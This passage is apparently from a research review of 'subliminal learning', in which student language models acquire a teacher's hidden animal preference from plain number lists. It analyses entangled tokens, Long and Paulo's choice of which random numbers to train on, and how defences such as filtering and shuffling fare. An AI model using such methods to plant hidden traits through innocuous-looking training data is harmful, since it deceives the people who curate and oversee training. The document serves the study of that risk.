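Zur and colleagues reasoned that if unlikely tokens carry the preference, a teacher that never writes them should pass on less of it. They tested this by restricting the teacher with two sampling rules. Nucleus sampling keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, and threshold sampling keeps only tokens whose probability exceeds a fixed value. Finlayson and colleagues explain that such rules are common in text generation, where sampling from the full distribution tends to produce unnatural words.

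With a threshold of 5%, the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, fell from 60% to about 28%. *Was It Owl a Dream* overstates this result by describing subliminal learning as no longer working under such sampling. Zur and colleagues conclude that unlikely tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it. Judging how much transmission the 28% represents requires comparing it with how often the model names the owl after training on an ordinary teacher's lists.

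At many positions, the 5% threshold may remove most of the numbers that the teacher would have written, not just the unlikely tail. Fewer than 20 tokens can each have a probability above 5%. If a teacher spread its choice evenly over a thousand numbers, each would have a probability of 0.1%, and none would pass. Filtering also makes the lists more repetitive and easier to predict, so the student has less to learn from them, and this alone could weaken transmission.

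A commenter on the blog post asked why anyone would filter out unlikely tokens, when Zur and colleagues had picked "087" for its high probability. When the model was asked about animals, "087" was likely compared with other numbers but far less likely than "owl". That doesn't tell us how likely it is in a list of numbers, where it may be as likely as any other. Deleting only the entangled numbers from each list would be a much cleaner test of whether the student needs them. Zur and colleagues mention this deletion as a possible defence.

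Nief and colleagues varied the teacher's temperature in Qwen. The preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most likely digit, which leaves no unlikely tokens in the lists. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unlikely tokens carry the preference. Zur and colleagues had treated this kind of sampling as equivalent to hard labels, from which a student could not recover the teacher's hidden information. The preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures, so unlikely digits may still matter for some animals.

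The cat result makes sense if the prompt changes which digit is most likely at a few positions. Nief and colleagues describe earlier work that found such "divergent tokens", which occur where the prompted teacher and an ordinary model predict different tokens. Leaving them out of the student's loss eliminated the transfer. A divergent token depends on its position in a particular list, so it could be a 4 in one place and a 7 in another.

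### Shuffling the numbers

Another commenter on Zur and colleagues' post quoted a more direct test of the role of individual numbers from the original paper. Cloud and colleagues had shuffled the numbers in the finished lists, in one version within each reply and in another across all the replies for an animal. Shuffling across replies greatly reduced transmission. They concluded that most of the effect came from "sequence-level effects, not ... specific numbers". The commenter confirmed with Cloud that they had moved whole numbers without scrambling their digits.

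Shuffling the numbers across replies doesn't change how often each one occurs, so Zur and colleagues' frequency ratios would be the same for the shuffled lists. If an excess of "087" were enough to teach a student to prefer owls, training on the shuffled lists should have worked too. Much of what the student learns must therefore come from how the numbers follow one another or how they fit the request.

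The result also rules out a simple version of the idea for Qwen, in which the digits within a number take the place of entangled tokens. Moving whole numbers doesn't change the order of the digits inside them, so the "0" in "087" still comes before the "8" and the "7".

Some transmission may have remained after shuffling, so single numbers may still contribute. Shuffling also creates lists that no teacher would have generated, and the student may respond to these differently. The commenter suggested a mixture of both effects, and pointed out that filtering out unlikely numbers also changes the sequences, so the fall from 60% to 28% is not clear evidence for entangled tokens.

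Nief and colleagues found another sign that the teacher's exact lists matter. They generated data with six random seeds for each setting, and most of the variation in transmission came from the data seed, with much less from the training seed. A steady excess of certain numbers should appear in every large sample from the same teacher and produce similar results each time. Whether the preference is transmitted therefore seems to depend on something that varies between samples.

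### Random numbers without a teacher

*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, November 2026) uses no teacher. Long and Paulo took 19,990 requests to continue a list and used a short Python script to fill the replies with uniform random numbers from 0 to 999, which contain no trace of any animal. They then chose which of these numbers the student should learn from.

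To choose, they estimated how each number in the data would affect the model's favourite animal. Training on one token *t* changes the weights by −*η* *g*ₜ, where *g*ₜ is the gradient of the loss on that token and *η* is the step size. The loss on some other answer *q* then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, g_q \cdot g_t$$

If the dot product is positive, learning the number makes that answer more likely. For elephants, Long and Paulo averaged the gradients for answering "elephant" to 50 questions about favourite animals, then subtracted the average for 16 other animals. The score therefore reflects a preference for elephants over other animals, not a general tendency to name an animal.

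The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a student on all the random numbers for one pass.
2. Use that student's gradients to score every number in the replies.
3. Mask some of the numbers, which means leaving them out of the loss. The model still reads them, but it doesn't learn to predict them.
4. Train a fresh student from the original model on the masked data, and ask for its favourite animal.

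Such scores are rough estimates. Long and Paulo calculated them with a software library called Bergson. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested several of the library's methods by retraining GPT-2 400 times and comparing the predicted effects with the real ones. A method that follows the whole course of training had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the real effects. Two methods that use a single snapshot of the model, as Long and Paulo's does, reached only 0.26 and 0.18. The score of any one number is therefore a weak guide, though errors may average out over thousands of numbers. The fourth step makes the result convincing because it measures what a new student does.

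Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct named the elephant in 17% of its answers before training. When Long and Paulo trained it with the 27% of numbers most opposed to elephants masked, the rate rose to 80%. Masking the numbers most favourable to elephants cut the rate almost to zero, and masking at random left it at 18% to 21%. The same method, applied to other animals, raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54%, for lions from 13% to 47% and for wolves from 4% to 45%. The rate reached only 6% to 8% for snakes, dragons and orangutans, which the model rarely names, and barely changed for polar bears. All figures are averages over five training seeds.

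The method works best in models that, like Llama, have a single token for a multi-digit number. This fits the idea that the model's output tokens matter. We would also expect it from the method itself, because Llama has a thousand number tokens to choose from at each position, while a model that writes digit by digit has ten.

### Is there a fixed link?

Long and Paulo's experiment supports the last step of the hypothesis in a general form. Learning to write some numbers and not others can change a model's favourite animal, even though the numbers have nothing to do with animals. The masked numbers stay in the text that the model reads, so the effect must come from learning to produce the unmasked ones.

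The effect is spread across many numbers, however. Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers by score, divided them into ten equal groups and masked one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1%, when they masked the most favourable group, to 50%, when they masked the least favourable. Masking the groups in between also changed the rate, but by less. Each number seems to push the model slightly in one direction or the other, and in random data these pushes roughly cancel.

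The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between models from the same training recipe with a different random seed or data order. This is evidence against learned associations, which models that read the same text should share. It counts less against crowding, because token vectors start from random values and could end up close to different neighbours each time. But the variation makes it harder to believe that Zur and colleagues found a number in Llama that also worked in Qwen.

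A fixed link should at least be visible in the untrained model, where Zur and colleagues looked for theirs. Long and Paulo repeated the elephant test with scores from Llama as Meta had released it:

| Share of numbers masked | Scores from the trained student: opposed numbers masked | Scores from the trained student: favourable numbers masked | Scores from the untrained model: opposed numbers masked | Scores from the untrained model: favourable numbers masked |
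|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 25–28% | 12% |
| 27% | 80% | about 0% | 25–28% | 3% |
| 90% | 83% | about 0% | 25–28% | 1% |

On the logit scale, the rise from 17% to 80% is 3.0, while the rise from 17% to 28% is only 0.6. The untrained model therefore contained enough information about which numbers matter to lower the rate a good deal, but it did poorly at predicting which ones would raise it. Most of what made a number favourable to elephants appeared only after the student had begun to learn the lists.

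The gap may simply come from inaccurate scores. The formula for the scores holds only for small changes in the weights, and a student that learns to write random numbers may move too far from its starting point for the scores to remain accurate. The link could then be constant even though the estimate was poor. Long and Paulo call their note preliminary and say they don't know why the method works.

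The numbers that Chauhan and Shah put in the prompt hardly affected Llama's preference for cats, but Long and Paulo raised the cat's rate 27-fold in the same model by choosing which random numbers it learned. So a number that does little in a prompt may still have an effect in training, or the numbers that matter in training may be ones that Chauhan and Shah didn't try. To find out, one could put each of Llama's 1,110 number tokens in a prompt and compare its effect on "cat" with its average score in Long and Paulo's data. A strong correlation would mean that the same numbers work in both settings. Each score is for a single occurrence of a number, so it would also help to check how often the same number favours cats in one list and disfavours them in another.

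Zur and colleagues use elephants as their example of an animal that number counts can't identify, yet elephants gave Long and Paulo their most striking result. In Llama, numbers can change the preference for elephants a lot. If that is also true in Qwen, number counts failed to identify elephants there more because of the teacher's lists than because of a lack of connection between numbers and elephants.

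### The same lists with different training settings

Nief and colleagues kept the lists and the output matrix fixed and changed how the student trained. The strength of the preference varied widely, and not only for owls and cats, though it should have varied little if a link in that matrix carried the preference. The preference for eagles rose from a baseline of 4.7% to 71.9% at LoRA rank 128 but to only 22.8% at rank 8, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Two other optimisers gave results similar to the default one, so the limit on the size of the LoRA add-on seems to be what matters.

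This fits the geometry of the output layer, which nearly always leaves a way to make certain digits more likely without affecting the animals. A student with a small add-on has fewer such ways available. Nief and colleagues found that a single direction in the add-on, its first singular vector, was enough to reproduce most of the effect at ranks below 64. A student with a larger add-on apparently matches the teacher's digits in some other way. On this account, whether the two tokens are entangled depends on how the student learns the digits.

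The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. These are the percentages of answers that named the wolf after training at rank 32 on lists from a wolf-loving teacher:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

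The ChatGPT prompt differs from the default only in the names of the model and its maker. The wolf's rate reached 95.7% when the training and testing prompts matched. Under an empty prompt, Qwen probably names the wolf about 13% of the time after any training on these lists, since the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt did so 13.0% of the time. The 12.9% under an empty prompt is therefore probably not a remnant of the effect, even though it is above the 8.9% baseline.

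The best prompt also depended on the animal. At rank 8, cats reached 39.0% with Qwen's prompt in both training and testing but 0.6% with the ChatGPT prompt in both. For wolves, the figures were 20.8% and 97.9%. A fixed link between numbers and animals can't explain this reversal, because changing "Qwen" to "ChatGPT" in the student's prompt doesn't change the teacher's numbers or the student's output vectors.

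Nief and colleagues applied the add-on to some tokens of the input and not others. Most of the effect survived when they applied it only to the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little survived when they applied it to everything except that word. The student had stored the preference largely as a change in how its early layers process its own name. That explains how training on number lists can change an answer about animals, since the same name appears at the start of both conversations.

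They then copied the outputs of those early layers into a model without the add-on, under a different system prompt. This restored the preference when they inserted the outputs at many earlier positions in the text, but not when they inserted them at the last token before the answer. If the fine-tuning had simply pushed the final hidden state towards "wolf", inserting the outputs at the last token should have worked best. The later layers evidently have to pass the signal along before it affects the answer, so an overlap between output vectors explains at most a small part of the effect.

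Finally, subliminal learning doesn't appear mainly in models with single tokens for numbers such as "087", as it should if it depended on those tokens. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3, which both split numbers into digits, according to Cacioli. They found almost none in Llama 3.1, the only one of the three with a token for "087". But OpenAI's models show the effect reliably, and the company's recent open models also have single tokens for numbers of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*.

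Long and Paulo's result makes Llama's failure more puzzling, because a smaller Llama model readily changed its favourite animal once they had picked the right random numbers. The larger model's preference may be harder to change. Or the larger model may be as sensitive to numbers as the others, but a Llama teacher whose prompt mentions wolves may not write the numbers that would make a student name wolves. One could test the second possibility by using Long and Paulo's method to check whether numbers favourable to wolves are more common in a Llama teacher's lists than in an ordinary model's.

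## Why would one number in a prompt work when in-context exposure failed?

A student model acquires its teacher's preference by training on the teacher's number lists. Cloud and colleagues found no such effect when the lists were only in the model's prompt, yet Zur and colleagues report changing a model's answer with one number in the prompt and no training. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in many ways.

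### What the null result covers

*Subliminal Learning*, a summary of the original paper on DAIR.AI's teaching site, says that a model doesn't take on the trait when it sees the teacher's examples in its prompt without fine-tuning. The AI news site The Decoder reports a different failure, that in-context learning didn't reliably detect the hidden traits. Similarly, Cloud says in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at telling which ones go with a trait.

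A model might name owls more often after reading an owl-lover's lists and still be unable to pick those lists out, so Cloud's remark doesn't show that reading the lists doesn't change the model's preference. The DAIR.AI summary does report no change, but it gives neither the number of lists in the prompt nor how often the model named the animal, so a small effect remains possible.

Two studies examined a model's internal state while it read such lists, and neither found a shift towards the animal. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025), a blog post about Google's Gemma 2 9B, compares 10,000 lists from each of five animal-loving teachers with 10,000 ordinary ones. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The teachers' lists activated more features than ordinary lists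 did, but most of the extra ones concerned numbers, and animal features were about as common with ordinary lists. (GPT-4o mini sorted the features by topic, a method the post describes as not rigorous.) A simple classifier could still distinguish the two kinds of list using the raw internal state. Boonbandansook and colleagues measured how far a dolphin-lover's lists moved a model in the direction of "liking dolphins", and could not distinguish the effect from that of neutral lists.

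### Reading the lists and training on them

Perhaps the lists in a prompt contain too little information. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish lists written by a Qwen model that prefers pandas from those written by a control model. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random list from the panda model above a random control list, was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. If the scores follow bell curves and the lists are independent, averaging over ten lists would raise this to 0.59, over a hundred to 0.77 and over a thousand to 0.99. A model that could tell the lists apart only as well as this classifier would therefore need hundreds of them to recognise the panda model, and the student trains on 10,000.

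The model's own probabilities contain much more information, though. On such lists, Hu and colleagues measured a loss 0.106 lower with the teacher's prompt than with Qwen's default prompt. If that is an average per token, as is usual, a hundred tokens (about two lists) favour the teacher's prompt by a factor of e^10.6, or about 40,000. Some of that evidence probably comes from the prompt's general tone and would be the same for any animal, but two lists should be plenty for an ideal reader to see that the default prompt didn't produce them.

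But a model that just reads the lists has to come up with the right prompt, while the ideal reader already has it and only needs to compare it with another. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of the lists and had it propose system prompts over many rounds, each time with the scores of its earlier proposals. None of the 20 final prompts named the teacher's animal. One began "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver", which is a sensible description of the data. GPT-5.4-mini did not write the lists, so this is weaker evidence than a test on Qwen itself would be.

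Hu and colleagues had much more success when they trained the prompt. They froze Qwen's weights, put 128 vectors where the words of the system prompt would go, and adjusted the vectors by gradient descent to make the lists more likely. Then they asked the model to put the vectors into words, and kept the sentences that best predicted the lists. The resulting prompts named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 cases, and with these prompts the model gave that animal in 88% of its answers. So a prompt can transmit the trait without any change to the weights. The trait comes through when someone repeatedly adjusts the weights or the prompt to fit the lists, which doesn't happen when the model only reads them.

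Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, explain why adjustment can work with a faint signal. They assume that the log-probability of a reply *r* to a request *p* under a system prompt *s* is roughly a dot product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the request and reply together:

$$\log P(r \mid p, s) \approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(p, r)$$

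The owl prompt then corresponds to a direction, *v*, which is its own vector minus the vector for an empty prompt. Any reply that the owl prompt makes more likely has a positive dot product with *v*. The teacher's lists tend to be replies of this kind, each by a small amount, and fine-tuning on *n* of them moves the model in a direction that depends on their sum:

$$v\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi(p_i, r_i) > 0$$

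The consistent part of the sum grows in proportion to *n*, while the random part grows only in proportion to √*n*. Ten thousand examples can therefore have a clear combined effect even if the tilt is too small to detect in ten. A model that reads the lists one after another in its prompt may not add them up this way. The lists also wouldn't all fit, because ten thousand lists of ten three-digit numbers contain 300,000 digits. Qwen uses one token per digit, so this exceeds the context window of its 7-billion-parameter version.

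As Chauhan and Shah describe it, a theorem by Cloud and colleagues shows that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average, as long as the two models started from the same weights. The theorem doesn't apply to a model whose weights stay fixed, so it is consistent with the failure of in-context exposure. But it doesn't easily explain the standard owl experiment either, as *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* points out. A teacher that loves owls only because of its system prompt has the same weights as the student, so the student's weights have nothing to move towards.

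### Ordinary lists and a chosen number

Boonbandansook and colleagues call subliminal prompting "in-context" subliminal learning, but it differs from the failed experiment, in which a teacher's lists barely exposed the model to the entangled number. Suppose an ordinary model uses all thousand numbers from 0 to 999 equally often, and an owl-loving teacher writes "087" 20% more often. In a prompt with 100 lists of ten numbers, "087" would appear 1.2 times on average instead of once. The subliminal prompt that Velmurugan prints contains the number three times in three short sentences, with no other numbers around it.

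A toy calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose that each number in a prompt shifts the logit of "owl" by some amount, that these shifts average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that a set of lists shifts the logit by the average over its numbers. The best of a thousand numbers would have a shift of about 3.2, so on its own it would raise "owl" from 1% to about 20%. If the teacher favours numbers according to their shifts, so that the best one turns up 20% more often than usual, the average shift over its lists is only 0.06, and "owl" goes from 1% to 1.06%. Cloud and colleagues would not have detected this change, even though every number in this model has an effect and the teacher favours the numbers that raise "owl".

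The averaging is an assumption. If the shifts added up instead, a thousand numbers from this teacher would raise the logit by more than 50, and the null result would be strong evidence against any such link. But lists of random numbers would then also shift the logit by about 30 in one direction or the other, and someone would very likely have noticed.

The target of the search also matters. Hu and colleagues tried several automated searches for a string of tokens that, as a system prompt, would make the teacher's lists more likely. The best string cut the loss to 0.452, well below the 0.516 of Qwen's default prompt, but it raised the share of answers naming the teacher's animal only from 5% to 9%. Zur and colleagues skipped the lists and looked for numbers that the model ranks highly when it is about to name the animal, which targets the answer they wanted to change far more directly.

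The two prompts also differ in their instructions. A series of number lists leads the model to produce more numbers, and nothing in it concerns favourite animals. "You love the number 087" is already about favourites, and the full prompt probably tells the model to let that love affect its answers. Without such an instruction, even a number with a documented connection to an animal may have little effect. The commenter who traced 121 to a plate of a snowy owl found that chatbots relate the number to owls in context, but only weakly. Most numbers in a teacher's lists have no such connection.

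Cloud and colleagues tested whether the data that a teacher normally produces can change the preference of a model that reads it. Zur and colleagues tested whether at least one number can do so, given a search for that number and an added instruction. Such a number can exist even if the teacher's normal data has no effect.

### Does success in prompting predict success in training?

If the two kinds of prompt can behave so differently, prompting and fine-tuning might too. Zur and colleagues link the two methods by pointing to an overlap in which animals respond to each. The overlap suggests a connection, but it would also appear if some animals were easy to elicit by any method, and there is now some evidence that such animals exist.

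*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which students trained on data from a teacher with no preference. Their probabilities of naming various animals still shifted, and the size of the shift was strongly related to how likely the model was to name that animal before training. The blog post on Gemma reports a similar result for the 2-billion-parameter version. When training made students name an animal more often, lists from teachers that preferred other animals raised the rate just as much or more.

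The shared failures are no more conclusive, since an animal may fail in one experiment just because the student trained on the wrong lists of numbers. The lion is one of these failures, yet Long and Paulo more than tripled its rate in Llama by choosing which random numbers the student learned from. Boonbandansook and colleagues took animals that had not transferred and sorted each one's lists by how strongly they pushed a model towards preferring that animal. Training on the top half produced the preference, and training on the bottom half reduced it below its starting level.

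Velmurugan made the most direct comparison, testing whether three measures from his prompting experiments predicted how well a student model picked up a preference for each of 16 animals in someone else's fine-tuning runs. None did so reliably. The rank correlation was 0.11 for a measure of how early in the model the number starts to influence the answer. It was higher, at 0.56, for a measure based on the similarity of output vectors, but with only 16 animals and three measures tested, this fell short of his threshold. A benchmark from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which pushes the model's internal state directly towards a trait, reached 0.77. Each animal had only one training run, so some of the outcomes will be due to chance, and no measure could have predicted them perfectly.

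The steering benchmark's success fits an account of fine-tuning that doesn't need entangled numbers. In this account, a student can lower its loss on the lists by learning one constant push to its internal state, close to the push from the teacher's prompt, which is much easier than memorising thousands of sequences. Individual numbers would then matter only as evidence of the push. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this account the most predictive current theory.

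Van der Weijden and colleagues also had Qwen teachers write lists of single digits instead of three-digit numbers. They expected a weaker effect because single digits can carry less hidden information, but the effect was stronger for every animal except the panda. These lists contain neither "23" nor "087" as a number, so training evidently works without the numbers that Zur and colleagues put in their prompts, though the digits themselves could still have ties to animals.

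### A deciding experiment

To settle the matter, someone should run both designs in the same model with the same questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the obvious choice, because fine-tuning transmits preferences in it and Zur and colleagues used it when they reported their jump for "cat". The last three columns of this table give the expected change in how often the model answers "cat", depending on what makes subliminal prompting work.

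| Added to the prompt | The number is enough | The number needs the instruction | The instruction works with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from a cat-loving teacher | Little or none | None | None |
| The same lists, enriched with "23" | Rises with the share of "23" | None | None |
| Lists of random numbers | None | None | None |
| "You love the number 23" | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| "You love the number 512" | None | None | Rises |

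If the cat-lover's lists raised the rate by more than random lists did, the original null result would be in doubt, or would hold only for short prompts. Adding the sentence "You love these numbers" to the first three prompts as well would test whether the lists lacked only an instruction.

For the enriched lists, one could replace 1%, 10% and then 50% of the numbers with "23", and make a matching set with an arbitrary number such as "58", in case repetition alone changes the answer. Tang and colleagues designed a subtler method for training data. They count how often each number comes first in the teacher's replies, then replace all the numbers in the lists with independent draws from that distribution. This keeps the teacher's most frequent numbers but removes any pattern in their order. In another version, they keep the shape of the distribution but assign the high frequencies to different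 numbers, so the lists are just as repetitive but the teacher's most frequent numbers are no longer the most common.

Whoever runs the test should keep Qwen's default system prompt throughout and put the sentence about loving a number after it, because Nief and colleagues' student models answered very differently when that prompt changed. They should also pick the entangled number in advance, using a question that isn't in the test.

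The score should come from sampled answers. Asking the 50 free-form questions from *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* 100 times each, with fresh lists every time, would give 5,000 answers per condition. If the answers are roughly independent, this sample would detect a rise in "cat" from 9.5% to 11.2% about four times in five. The researchers should also record how many answers name any animal. After a hundred number lists, a model might answer a question about animals with another number, which would lower the rate of "cat" even if its preference for cats hadn't changed. Even without lists in the prompt, the share of valid answers from van der Weijden and colleagues' Qwen students fell from about 99% to about 50% after training on numbers from an animal-loving teacher.

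It would be best to do this for all 18 animals and count every animal in every condition, as the LessWrong post's confusion matrices do. If "23" makes the model name cats, but also dogs and penguins, its effect isn't specific to cats. These counts would also show how often the model names each animal after random lists and arbitrary numbers, which measures how easy that animal is to elicit in general.

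Fine-tuning students on the same sets of lists would then test whether the prompting result carries over to training. If "23" transmits the preference, students trained on the enriched lists should name cats more often than students trained on the teacher's original lists, and enrichment with "58" should make no such difference. One could also repeat the comparison of prompting and training across the 18 animals after subtracting each animal's response to the random lists. If the two were still correlated, Zur and colleagues' inference would be much stronger.
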